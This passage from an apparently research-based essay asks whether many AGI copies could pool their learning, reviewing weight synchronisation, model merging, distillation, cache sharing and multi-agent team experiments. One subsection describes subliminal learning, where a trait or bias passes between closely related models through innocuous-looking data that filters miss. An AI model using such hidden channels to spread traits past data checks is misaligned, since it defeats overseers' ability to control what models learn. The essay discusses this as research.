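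However, LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024. No one has published a test of these methods on a frontier model with a trillion weights. The copies in all these runs were also learning the same task, predicting text, and they merged their changes often. Copies that had spent months in different jobs would be harder to merge.

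### Sending new weights to working copies

An owner could also train one central model and send the new weights to every server. Developers already do this in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. One set of chips runs the model on the tasks while another computes new weights and repeatedly sends them to the first.

Inside a data centre, sending a model's updated weights takes seconds. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) updated trillion-weight models in 1.3 seconds. It did this by having many training chips send different parts of the model at once, since a single network card at 400 gigabits a second would need 20 seconds to send a terabyte. *TENT* (2026) reports that updating models of similar size on hundreds of GPUs takes tens of seconds.

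Servers can pass an update to one another, so the sender doesn't have to contact each one. In *When Shards Fly*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) arrange the receivers in chains, where each one passes the data on while it is still receiving. They updated a 30-billion-weight model in about a third of a second. In their system, every server stops work until the slowest has the complete new version, which keeps the copies identical. The paper cites another team's report that weight transfers left GPUs idle for up to 27 per cent of production time.

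Between data centres, it helps to send only the weights that have changed. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) compares this with sending everything, for a 30-billion-weight model.

| Link between the data centres | Sending everything | Sending only the changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 gigabits a second | 8,741 seconds | 477 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 1,080 seconds | 71 seconds |
| 10 gigabits a second | 314 seconds | 31 seconds |

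A tenfold faster link cuts the last figure by only about half, because preparing and installing the update also takes time. Without a slow link between the machines, the same method still took about 12 seconds.

Because of rounding, few stored weights change at each training step. Servers often store weights in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighboring values in this format are about 0.00006 apart. A typical reinforcement-learning step changes a weight by around 0.000003, so the stored value usually stays the same. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) shows that this holds for most weights at each step. The training machines keep more precise values, in which the small changes add up until they are large enough to change the 16-bit value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that sending only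 the changed 16-bit values makes an update up to about 100 times smaller and leaves the results of training identical to the last bit. A 100-fold reduction would cut the time to update the trillion weights at 1 gigabit a second from 2.2 hours to 80 seconds.

This works only for servers that already have the previous version. A server that has been off for a week needs every update it missed, or the whole file. The saving would be smaller after a large change to the weights, such as a month's learning sent all at once.

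Small add-ons are even easier to send, because they leave the main weights unchanged and supply a much smaller set of extra ones. *PreFT* (2026) describes loading new add-ons into a running server without restarting it.

The transfer times don't include the computation needed after new weights are installed. A server stores calculations for each instance's context, and those calculations came from the old weights. The system in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) therefore discards them at every update, and the model has to process the context again. For a million tokens and a trillion-weight model that uses all its weights on every token, this takes at least 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per instance, or about 33 minutes of an H100's full output. An owner with many long-running copies would have good reason to update them once a night instead of once a minute.

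### Reading takes longer than sending

If the copies share what they know as text, a note reaches all of them in a fraction of a second, but each copy still has to read it.

If 1,000 agents each write 50 tokens a second, together they produce 50,000 tokens a second. That is about 1.6 megabits a second, which a home connection could carry. An agent that tried to read it all would fill a million-token context in 20 seconds and a 10-million-token context in 200 seconds.

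Following the stream would also take a lot of computing. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 operations per weight to read each token, so an H100 at full efficiency can read about 5,000 tokens a second. Each agent would need ten H100s just to read what the others write, and the group would need 10,000. The total grows with the square of the group's size, because every agent has to read the output of every other agent. With a million agents, the stream would fill a million-token context in a fiftieth of a second.

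So no instance can follow all the others, however fast the network is. One way round this is for the 1,000 agents to work in groups of ten, with each agent writing a 200-token summary every hour. Each group's summaries would be combined into one of the same length, then those would be combined ten at a time, and so on. No agent would have to read more than 2,000 tokens an hour, and after three levels a single summary would cover everyone. But the agents would have written 180 million tokens in that hour, and the final summary would have room for only 200. There might be space to mention that most projects are on schedule, but not to include what each agent has learned about its client.

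Dividing the work among teams also reduces how much each agent has to read. An agent that reads only what it and nine colleagues write takes in 500 tokens a second and fills its context in 33 minutes. Each team would know its own work well but almost nothing about the other teams' work, as in large companies.

The remaining option is to learn in the weights, which takes less computing than reading when the group is large. Training on a token takes about three times as much computing as reading it. If 1,000 agents all read the same token, they use 1,000 readings' worth of computing, whereas a central trainer can train on it once, using three readings' worth, and send the result to every agent. Even if the model had to be trained on each token 100 times before it learned anything useful, training would take less than a third of the computing that the agents' reading would. It would also leave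 the agents' contexts free for their own work.

In one proposal, ordinary instances send a few kilobytes of text to a few thousand central GPUs whenever they meet something new or difficult. The central GPUs train on these cases and send back small updates, so few instances are more than a few hours out of date. If a million instances each sent 10 kilobytes an hour, the total would be about 22 megabits a second. Training a 100-billion-weight model once on that text would take about 420 H100s running at full efficiency. The proposal is well within the capacity of present networks and chips, but it works only if training on a million unrelated cases teaches the model all of them without damaging what it already knows.

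### What internet speed settles

Suppose an instance in Sydney discovers a fault in a supplier's part and takes 20 seconds to write a note about it. The note reaches London in about a tenth of a second. An instance there can read it almost at once, but might not look until someone asks about that part. If the developer wants the lesson in the weights instead, checking the note, training on it and testing the new model could easily take a day, and sending the update then takes seconds or minutes.

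Existing links are fast enough to give a whole fleet of copies the same weights every night and to deliver any particular message almost immediately. A network 100 times as fast would hardly speed up either way of sharing knowledge. Distance alone wouldn't stop the copies from exchanging data, but a copy that has received a file hasn't necessarily learned what another copy knows.

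## Experiments on merging what separate copies have learned

Merging what several copies have learned is harder than duplicating one of them, because the copies' weights differ once they have learned different things. Researchers have tested merging by training copies of one model on different subjects, combining them, and measuring what the combined model can do.

The same merge can look like a success or a failure depending on the measure. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained six copies of a 35-billion-weight model, each in a different skill, such as general reasoning or following instructions. The original model averaged 70.1 on tests of the six skills. The six specialists, each tested on its own skill, averaged 73.7. When the team averaged the weights of all seven models, the result scored 71.0. It kept 96 per cent of the specialists' score but only 24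 per cent of the 3.6 points they had gained by training. The 24 per cent matters more here, because the 96 per cent includes what every copy could already do before that training.

### Copies that merge often

Federated learning, like DiLoCo, averages the copies' changes at intervals, but each participant trains on its own private data. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) describes federated learning for language models, where each participant trains only a small set of weights added to the model. This might suit two law firms that use the same model, though the changes to the weights can still reveal something about the data.

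The averaged model performs worse when the participants have different kinds of data. In *Understanding Federated Learning from IID to Non-IID dataset*, Seo, Catak and Rong (2025) explain that this happens mainly because the weights that minimize error differ from one participant's data to another's.

The losses are usually modest. *Resource-Efficient Federated Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Data* (2025) compared five methods on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing. Their accuracy fell by between 2.7 and 4.9 per cent when the data went from similar to very different. *FedSODA* (2025) reports only a slight drop for its own method, with ten participants and models of 7 to 8 billion weights. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) found that differences in the data do harm mainly when they are extreme.

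Merging works least well for rare lessons. In *SafeLM* (2026), 50 participants learned to recognise different kinds of network attack. As their data grew less alike, overall accuracy fell from 98.0 to 94.2 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for recognising harmless traffic fell slightly, from 0.989 to 0.971, while the score for bots fell further, from 0.927 to 0.854. This matters because the one-system argument depends on every copy learning even what only a few have seen.

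As in the training runs over the internet, these participants were all learning the same task, and they merged their weights before the weights drifted far apart.

### Copies that merge once

In model merging, copies train separately to the end, and a developer then combines their weights without further training. If the original weights are *θ*₀ and copy *i* ends with *θ*ᵢ, its change is *τ*ᵢ = *θ*ᵢ − *θ*₀. The merged model is

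*θ*₀ + *λ*(*τ*₁ + *τ*₂ + … + *τ*ₙ)

With *λ* = 1/*n*, this is a plain average of the copies. Versions with a different *λ* are known as task arithmetic, and some methods first remove small or conflicting changes.

Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, merged two to eight copies of Google's PaLM-2, each trained on a different kind of task, such as summarising or answering questions. When the copies had 8 billion weights, a merge of two kept 66 per cent of the specialists' performance, and a merge of eight kept 39 per cent. When the copies came from a version that had already learned to follow instructions, the merges kept 91 and 86 per cent. Larger models generally merged better. These percentages are shares of the whole score, which includes what the model could do before its specialist training, so the share of new learning that survived could be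 much smaller.

Average scores also hide large differences between tasks. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, trained eight specialist copies of each of several models, one for each of eight language tasks. Merging the copies by plain averaging reduced accuracy by between 14 and 29 per cent relative to the specialists, depending on the model. With the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, the merged model judged whether a film review was positive almost as well as the specialist, with 94.5 per cent accuracy against 96.0. But on a test of what a pronoun refers to, accuracy fell from 78.9 to 19.7 per cent, far worse than guessing between the two possible answers. Bigger models didn't clearly help here. The average loss rose from 14 per cent in the 3-billion version to 19 per cent in the 14-billion version,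 but losses varied so much between tasks that the rise may mean little.

Cao and colleagues explain the losses geometrically. Suppose two copies represent the same sentence by points a distance Δ apart. If a merged model replaces both with a single point, that point must be at least Δ/2 from one of them. In their theorem, the minimum squared error is Δ² × *d*/(2(*d* + 1)), where *d* is the number of dimensions. That is Δ²/4 in one dimension and nearly Δ²/2 in thousands. For two copies, the midpoint always has a squared error of Δ²/4, so the larger figure can apply only to many copies spread as far apart as possible.

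Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that merging more copies helps. They trained nine specialists in subjects such as algebra, physics and programming at each of seven model sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and tested 10,866 merged models. For a given size, the average error in predicting text followed the rule

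error = *L* + *A*/(*k* + *b*)

where *k* is the number of specialists in the merge, *L* is a floor, and *A* and *b* are constants. If *b* is close to zero, going from one specialist to five removes 80 per cent of the error above the floor, and going to nine removes 89 per cent.

The studies' results are compatible, given what each one measured. Wang and colleagues averaged the error over all nine subjects, so a merge of several specialists could beat a single specialist even if each specialist was better than the merge in its own field. With equal weighting, the effect of a lesson that only one specialist learned still shrinks as *k* grows, as it does when copies average their gradients, so Wang and colleagues' rule doesn't mean that a model can absorb any number of lessons.

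Merging sometimes produces a model better than any of those merged. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) used twelve fine-tuned versions of each of four base models and found that merging by task arithmetic reliably beat the base model and every individual version, while five more elaborate methods did not. Yadav and colleagues found that merges of more than six large specialist models did better on unfamiliar tasks than one model trained on all the specialists' tasks together.

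### Why copies that drift too far can't be averaged

*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) describes a merged model that performed far worse than either of the models it came from. Those were two 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, one trained further on mathematics and the other on programming. On school mathematics problems, the two specialists scored 84.4 and 81.8 per cent, and the merged model scored 22.0. On a programming test, the mathematics specialist scored 34.1 per cent, the programming specialist 59.8 and the merged model 13.4.

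To predict failures like this, Lee and colleagues measure how much the copies' changes to each weight differ, by subtracting the square of the average change from the average of the squared changes. The result is zero if two copies both change a weight by +0.4, and 0.16 if one changes it by +0.4 and the other by −0.4. They then combine these figures into a score that also depends on the number of copies and how strongly the merge applies their changes. Of 22 merges, seven performed far worse than the original model. The score was high for five of those seven and for none of the 15 harmless merges. The team then predicted the results of 14 more merges in advance and got 12 right.

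Lee and colleagues trained one copy on Japanese web pages and another on biomedical abstracts. At a fixed learning rate, the score grew roughly with the square root of the amount of text, so four times as much text would about double it. More training at a higher learning rate made both copies better in their own fields but made a plain average of them fail. Copies that learn a lot before they merge could therefore be the hardest to average.

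Cao and colleagues found almost no connection between conflicts in the weights and failed merges, which seems to contradict this. But they measured conflict with ratios and angles, which largely leave out how far the copies have moved, and whether a merge fails may depend mainly on that distance. Lee and colleagues also found that counting the weights that changed in opposite directions gave misleading predictions.

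The paper's repair method, PRISM, shrinks the averaged changes and removes the small ones. It brought the merged model back to 81.4 on school mathematics. On harder mathematics, the merged model scored 30.2, while the specialists scored 53.6 and 41.4. In all five failed merges that the score had flagged, PRISM kept the model about as good as the original, so it prevented damage but combined little of what the copies had learned.

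A developer can avoid averaging by keeping each copy's knowledge in a separate part of a larger model. *FlexOlmo* (2025) did this with specialists trained on separate collections of text, using a small network to choose which parts to run for each token. A version with four parts averaged 47.8 on a set of tests, compared with 38.8 without the training that prepares the parts to work together. A model of the same kind trained on all the data at once scored 51.5, but used twice the compute. The disadvantage of separate parts is that the model grows with each copy added. The full *FlexOlmo* model has eight parts and 37 billion weights, so a thousand copies' knowledge would need about 4.6 trillion weights at the same size per part.

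### Specialists that teach one model

The most successful experiments use distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. In the simplest form, the student trains on answers that the teacher has written. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer, and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to the possible next tokens at each point. Training then reduces

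sum over tokens of *p* × log(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is the student's probability for a token and *q* the teacher's. If the student gives two words 50 per cent each and the teacher gives them 90 and 10, the sum is about 0.51. It reaches zero when they agree. With several teachers, each question goes to the specialist in that subject.

Liang and colleagues compared ways of combining their six specialists into one model of the same size.

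| Method | Share of the specialists' gain recovered |
|---|---|
| Training on the specialists' correct answers | 10.7% |
| Averaging the weights | 24.1% |
| Basic on-policy distillation | 30.0% |
| Best merge, which first drops small or conflicting changes | 42.3% |
| Best earlier version of on-policy distillation | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues' full method | 97.0% |

Their method averages the weights first and then distils. Averaging alone works poorly, but it prepares the student for distillation, because a student learns little from a teacher whose likely next words are quite different from its own. In general reasoning, averaging raised the overlap between the student's and the specialist's 32 most likely next tokens from 68.8 to 75.3 per cent. The method also trains mostly on questions that a specialist gets right and the original model gets wrong. The team tested four of the six skills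 only on its own unpublished tests, which is one reason for caution about the results.

*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains from averaging. Five copies of a 30-billion-weight model that handles images and text were trained as specialists. The original model averaged 58.1 over five subjects, and the best specialist in each subject averaged 70.9. An equal merge scored 67.6, which is 74 per cent of the specialists' gain over the original, and a short period of distillation raised it to 69.8, or 91 per cent. But one specialist scored 68.4 by itself because it had trained on all five subjects before it specialised. The merge therefore had less separate knowledge to combine than the number of specialists suggests.

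Developers now use distillation to build complete models. *Motif 3* (2026) describes combining seven specialists, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining a specialist trained to reason and act with another trained to be helpful and safe. In *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), four teachers of the same origin share a design and vocabulary, so the student can learn from them more easily.

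The method needs a lot of preparation. Liang and colleagues' main training stage used about 42,000 new questions, or nearly 6,000 for each specialist. At that rate, a thousand specialists would need almost 6 million. The developer would also need a way to tell which answers were right, which is easier for mathematics than for what one copy has learned about a client's habits.

### Learning from another copy's records

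Copies could also learn from logs of each other's work. But a log may leave out the reason for a decision, as in the earlier hospital example, and more logs of the same kind wouldn't supply it. According to Genewein and colleagues, such third-person observations can be "causally insufficient" for learning to make decisions.

Recording the missing information would help, as would letting the second copy make some decisions itself and observe the results. On-policy distillation does something similar by correcting the student's own output. This may partly explain why it did better than training on the specialists' answers, although a simpler explanation is that the student practices recovering from its own mistakes. A teacher that has information the student lacks could still give misleading corrections.

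### Traits that pass only between close relatives

A 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests that copies can also pass on traits that nobody intended them to share. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains that the researchers told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model on these numbers, and it sometimes became obsessed with cats too. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found that it happened only when the two models started from the same or closely matched weights.

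A simple linear example shows why the starting weights would matter. Suppose a model's output is the dot product of its weights and its input *x*. A teacher and a student both start with weights *w*, and training changes the teacher's to *w* + *δ*, so their outputs differ by *δ*·*x*. A training step toward the teacher's output changes the student's weights by *η*(*δ*·*x*)*x*, where *η* is a small positive number. The component of this change along *δ* is *η*(*δ*·*x*)²/|*δ*|, which can't be negative. The student therefore takes on some of the teacher's change, or none, even if the input is unrelated to what the teacher learned. If the student starts from different weights *u*, the step is *η*((*w* + *δ* − *u*)·*x*)*x*, which can move it in either direction along *δ*.

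The effect may be less general than it first appeared. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to a model's weights. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. They also found it in an open model from Alibaba, and other researchers found it in one from Google.

If the effect holds up, copies of one AGI could pass on a bias through data that looks harmless, and a filter on the data wouldn't catch it. An AGI from a rival developer would be mostly unaffected. Rivals can still learn from each other's answers through ordinary distillation, but unlike copies, they can't usefully average their weights, because the weights play different roles in each model.

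### New lessons that damage old ones

Training a model on something new can make it worse at what it already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Chang and colleagues trained one specialist copy in science and mathematics, which raised its score in those subjects from 58.3 to 72.9 but cut its score for finding items on a computer screen from 51.3 to 15.9. Merging it with the other specialists raised the screen score to 77.0, because another copy had learned that skill.

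An owner who updated a fleet every night would face the problem repeatedly. If each update preserved 99.9 per cent of older abilities and the losses compounded, about 69 per cent would remain after a year. Most merging experiments combine copies only once, so they provide little evidence about how losses would accumulate over repeated updates.

Recent work on continual learning tries to limit each update to a small part of the model. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses a model that has a large table of memory slots and reads only a few of them for any input. Training on a new fact changes only some of the slots. Models trained by changing all the weights or by adding a LoRA suffered catastrophic forgetting, while this model learned new facts and forgot much less.

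*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) applied the idea to models trained without such a table. One of its methods updates only the slots that matter for the new material but not for other text. The models learned quickly and forgot little, whereas changing all the weights taught them little and severely damaged their mathematical ability.

These results are promising, but the tests cover small sets of facts, far less than a thousand copies would learn in a year of different jobs. Many researchers are working on continual learning, but Genewein and colleagues still list it among the clear practical limitations of today's models. They expect an AGI to be able to keep learning without catastrophic forgetting. If they are right, the first AGI will have a better solution to forgetting than any tested so far, but that alone wouldn't solve the problem of merging what many copies have learned.

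### Sending internal states instead of text

Copies can also send each other their key-value caches, the numbers they store for each token as they read, without changing any weights. Some methods send less. *Beyond tokens* (2026) lists some that send only the numbers from a single stage of the calculation, and the method in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends the cache from only one layer.

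The exchange is simplest between copies of the same model. *KVMARK* (2026) explains that when two models have the same architecture, the receiver's layers can take the sender's cache without extra training. It also cites a method that sends only 10 to 20 per cent of the cached positions. That would cut the 1.4 gigabytes for a 1,000-token note in the earlier example to between 140 and 280 megabytes. *Agent Primitives* (2026) joins one copy's cache to another's and renumbers the positions into one sequence. It uses the same model on both sides to ensure that the cached values mean the same thing to the receiver.

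Different models usually need a converter to use each other's caches. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trained a small network to translate one model's cache for another. Pairs of models connected this way were on average 6.4 to 14.2 per cent more accurate than single models, and about 3.1 to 5.4 per cent more accurate than pairs that exchanged text. They also answered about 2.5 times as fast as the pairs that exchanged text, because the sender didn't have to generate any.

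That converter requires both models to have the same text in view, which would be rare for copies in different jobs. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) built one that sends a summary of what the receiver lacks. In early tests with different contexts, it gave 23 per cent more exactly correct answers than sending text and was 8.5 times as fast. A version for models with the same context takes up 13 megabytes, compared with 956 for *Cache-to-Cache*. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) needs no training, but it works only if the two models' caches have the same shape and both models first read the same prompt.

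Internal states therefore carry information that text loses, and models don't have to be identical to use them. But the gains are modest, and a cache is temporary and takes up the receiving model's memory just as reading the text would. Sending a cache therefore works well for handing over a half-finished task but not for passing on a year's experience.

### How close this comes to "one learns, all know"

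Suppose an owner wants all thousand copies of a model to know on Tuesday what each one learned on Monday. If six of them had spent Monday in intensive training on well-defined skills, the owner could probably distil the results into one model nearly as good as each specialist at its own skill. This would take another training run, and the copies would remain different until it finished.

There is no comparable evidence for the other 994. These merging experiments used at most a dozen or so versions of a model, and the federated experiment with 50 participants taught them all the same task. The experiments also mostly taught skills that many users would want. Much of what a copy learns at work would be facts about one client or one machine. Averaging would dilute those facts, and few of the other copies would need them. With present methods, the owner would do better to put them in searchable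 notes and save training for lessons that many copies can use. Every copy could then look up what any other had recorded, but would know only the part it had read or trained on.

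## Experiments on teams of agents that share information

Copies that can't merge what they have learned can still write to each other. Researchers have tested how well this works by giving several instances of a language model, usually called agents, a shared task and letting them exchange text or files while their weights stay fixed. In most of the experiments, all the agents in a team run on the same model, so each team is a fair small-scale version of the copies in the one-system argument.

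### Pooling evidence that no agent has in full

The psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden-profile test in 1985 to study human groups. Each member of a group gets the same facts, which point to a wrong answer, plus a fact that nobody else has. The group can find the right answer only by combining the private facts, but nobody tells the members that their information differs.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapted the test for language models. In one task, four village leaders must decide where to evacuate. They all know that West City is across a bridge and has well-stocked hotels, and that East Town is through a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school with little privacy, and that there is a mudslide across its walking trails. Each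 leader also knows one private fact. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, and the second that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a huge fire is blocking the truck. The first two private facts together rule out the bridge and the other two rule out the tunnel, which leaves North Hill, although it looks like the worst choice from the shared facts alone.

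Li and colleagues tested 15 models on HiddenBench, their set of 65 tasks of this kind. After discussion, groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time on average, while a single agent given all the facts did so 80.7 per cent of the time. The best groups, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for one agent with all the facts.

People have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, groups of four people scored 38.5 per cent after a 15-minute chat, and people who had all the facts from the start scored 60.4 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 23.3 per cent in groups and 73.3 per cent when given all the facts, so it was better than people at reasoning from complete evidence but worse at pooling separate pieces of evidence.

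The GPT-4.1 agents in a group mostly agreed with each other by the end, even though they had not pooled all the information they held. Under several of the instructions that Li and colleagues tried, the share of agents that chose correctly exactly matched the share of groups with a correct majority, which suggests that the members of a group nearly always voted together.

To find out where the discussions went wrong, Li and colleagues changed the rules of discussion on 18 of the tasks.

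| Rule | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises everything said so far after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents share one or two facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, then weigh the evidence before voting | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent states every fact it has in its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could reason well from the facts once someone had mentioned them, but in ordinary discussion they tended to repeat what everyone already knew and agree too early. The instructions encouraged this by limiting each message to a sentence or two. But asking GPT-4.1 agents to share everything they knew raised their score on the three original tasks only to 46.7 per cent.

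An owner of AGI copies could require them to share everything they know. That rule is easy to follow when each agent has a handful of facts, but no copy could read everything that thousands of others had learned in a month. Without such a rule, discussion raised the score by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. Li and colleagues had only five to seven tasks for most group sizes, however.

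More recent models still have the problem. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, ran HiddenBench on 12 models. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 95 per cent when each agent had all the facts but only 43 per cent after ordinary discussion. They then added a controller, a program that tracks how confident the agents are, how much they disagree and whether the discussion has produced anything new. At each turn it prompts one agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or offer new evidence. With a controller that followed fixed rules, the average score across the models rose from 26 to 83 per cent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got every task right.

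The controller uses a lot of computation, because it tries out every possible next step before choosing one. The comparison may also be inexact, since the scores with the controller appear to be fractions of 45 discussions and the others fractions of 195. Still, the improvement is too large for that to explain. It suggests that a group's knowledge depends heavily on how its discussion is organised, even when the model stays the same.

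*Silo-Bench* (2026) reports a different failure. In its 1,620 experiments, agents actively exchanged information but failed to combine it into a correct answer. On complex tasks, coordination cancelled out the benefit of working in parallel, and groups in which one agent emerged as leader did worse. This can be reconciled with Li and colleagues' results, because the four facts in an evacuation task are easy to combine once they are all known. An AGI's copies could face both problems, since much of their work would involve more than four facts. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) likewise concludes that current agents don't reliably turn scattered observations into good joint decisions.

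### What a message has to contain

Agents can also fail because they share their conclusions instead of their evidence. In an example from Chu and Shen's *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50 per cent chance that the delivery matches the order. They learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but they can find out whether it matches by exchanging the names of the connectors.

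In a test with 60 combinations of orders and products, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 cases, while passing on the specifications gave the right answer in all 60. The agents running on two Qwen models had calculated their own probabilities perfectly, so for those agents the loss of accuracy came entirely from what the messages left out.

When agents have independent evidence, they need to share only their probabilities, but the group still has to combine them correctly. Suppose a machine is as likely to be faulty as not, and three sensors, each right 70 per cent of the time, all report a fault. Each agent sees one sensor and puts the chance of a fault at 70 per cent. Averaging their estimates gives 70 per cent, but the correct odds are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a 93 per cent chance. With the correct formula, Chu and Shen's Qwen agents matched the exact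 answer in every case of a similar test.

Another test gave one agent an error code and a second agent a manual with 16 or 64 entries. With messages limited to 64 tokens, the pair answered all 100 cases correctly if the first agent began by sending its code, but only 74 if the second had to send as much of the manual as would fit. Writing the manual more compactly removed the difference. But when the manual had 1,024 entries and arrived complete, the model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly until Chu and Shen let it reason for up to eight times as long.

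For copies in different jobs, asking for information would usually be more efficient than sending everything to everyone. But in the hidden-profile tasks, no agent knows that the others have anything to add, so none has a reason to ask.

### Teams and single agents on the same budget

A team can do better than one agent simply because it uses more computing. To control for this, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave teams and single agents the same total budget. They compared five structures using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic:

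- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose answers a final step joins together without checking them;
- a centralised team, in which one agent directs the others;
- a decentralised team, whose members debate with one another;
- a hybrid team, with both a director and messages between members.

The table gives the single agents' average scores and how much higher or lower the best and worst team structures scored, as a percentage of the single-agent score.

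| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks with 16 software tools | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

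Financial analysis divides easily. One agent can read news about regulation, another can read company filings, and a third can look at the effects on operations. The director then combines their findings. Making an object in Minecraft is harder to divide because each step depends on the one before, and there may be only three: find the recipe, place the materials and craft the object. One centralised team assigned an agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, leaving only the third to do necessary work.

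Across all the tests and team structures, the average change was −0.3 per cent. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Decentralised teams took 26 and hybrid teams 44, and their success rates, averaged over the tests, were within two percentage points of the single agent's. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns to the formula

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

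where *n* is the number of agents. Doubling a large team would therefore more than triple its turns, and a team of ten would need about 157. With a fixed budget, each agent has less and less left for its own work. This formula describes averages over small teams and differs a good deal between structures, so it can't predict how a thousand agents would perform.

Kim and colleagues also suggest, on weak evidence, that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The effect is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for there being only six sets of tasks, and on the office tasks the best teams did slightly better than single agents, which scored 62.9 per cent. If the threshold did hold for an AGI, teams would add little to many of the tasks it could already do.

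Communication between agents can reduce mistakes as well as spread them. Teams whose members or director checked answers made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6 per cent more.

The cost of a team can rise steeply when nobody fixes the budget. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that agents use 15 times more tokens, but they don't say what the report compares the agents with.

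### Adding more agents

An owner with more chips might prefer to spend the extra computing on a larger team instead of dividing the same amount among more agents. In *Agensh* (2026), teams running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had six hours to reproduce complex programs. Their programs passed an average of 19.3 per cent of tests with one agent, 20.7 with eight, 26.5 with 32 and 28.8 with 128. For the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.9 per cent with one agent to 50.9 with 128 and 55.1 with 1,024.

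Each team had the same amount of time, so 128 agents could use about 128 times as much computing as one. This is a good result for an owner with a deadline and idle chips. It doesn't show that a team is the best way to use that much computing, because one agent could also have worked for longer or made many attempts. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) centers on this comparison between making one agent stronger and running more agents on the same budget.

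Some teams do well on that sort of comparison. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a method in which agents share their work as they go. With a small model, raising the number of agents from one to 16 increased the score on the web-search test from 38.1 to 65.3 per cent. With Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet, at about 3.5 million tokens per question, eight agents scored 79.8 per cent, compared with 73.0 for eight agents using a rival method and 72.0 for four agents using a more standard one. Eight agents with the small model took only about 5.4 times as many turns in total as one agent, because each finished sooner, whereas turns grew faster than team size in Kim and colleagues' experiments. So the amount of extra work that coordination adds depends a good deal on how the agents share information.

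With other methods, adding agents stops helping while the team is still small. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), debate improved answers to exam questions with up to four agents and made them worse with more. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance also rose and then fell as teams built from one model grew, while the number of tokens grew with the square of the team's size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use instead of accuracy and found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent at about eight agents.

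*Avalon-M1* (2026) cites tests by Anthropic in which teams of up to 100 agents worked on 24-hour tasks. Scores rose with team size, but by less and less. The paper also reports that the gain from coordination shrinks as the single agent gets stronger. The first AGI would be stronger than any of these agents, so the measured gains may overstate what a team would add on tasks of the same length. But an AGI's work could last months and include far more parts that copies could do in parallel, and the copies would have far more to tell each other.

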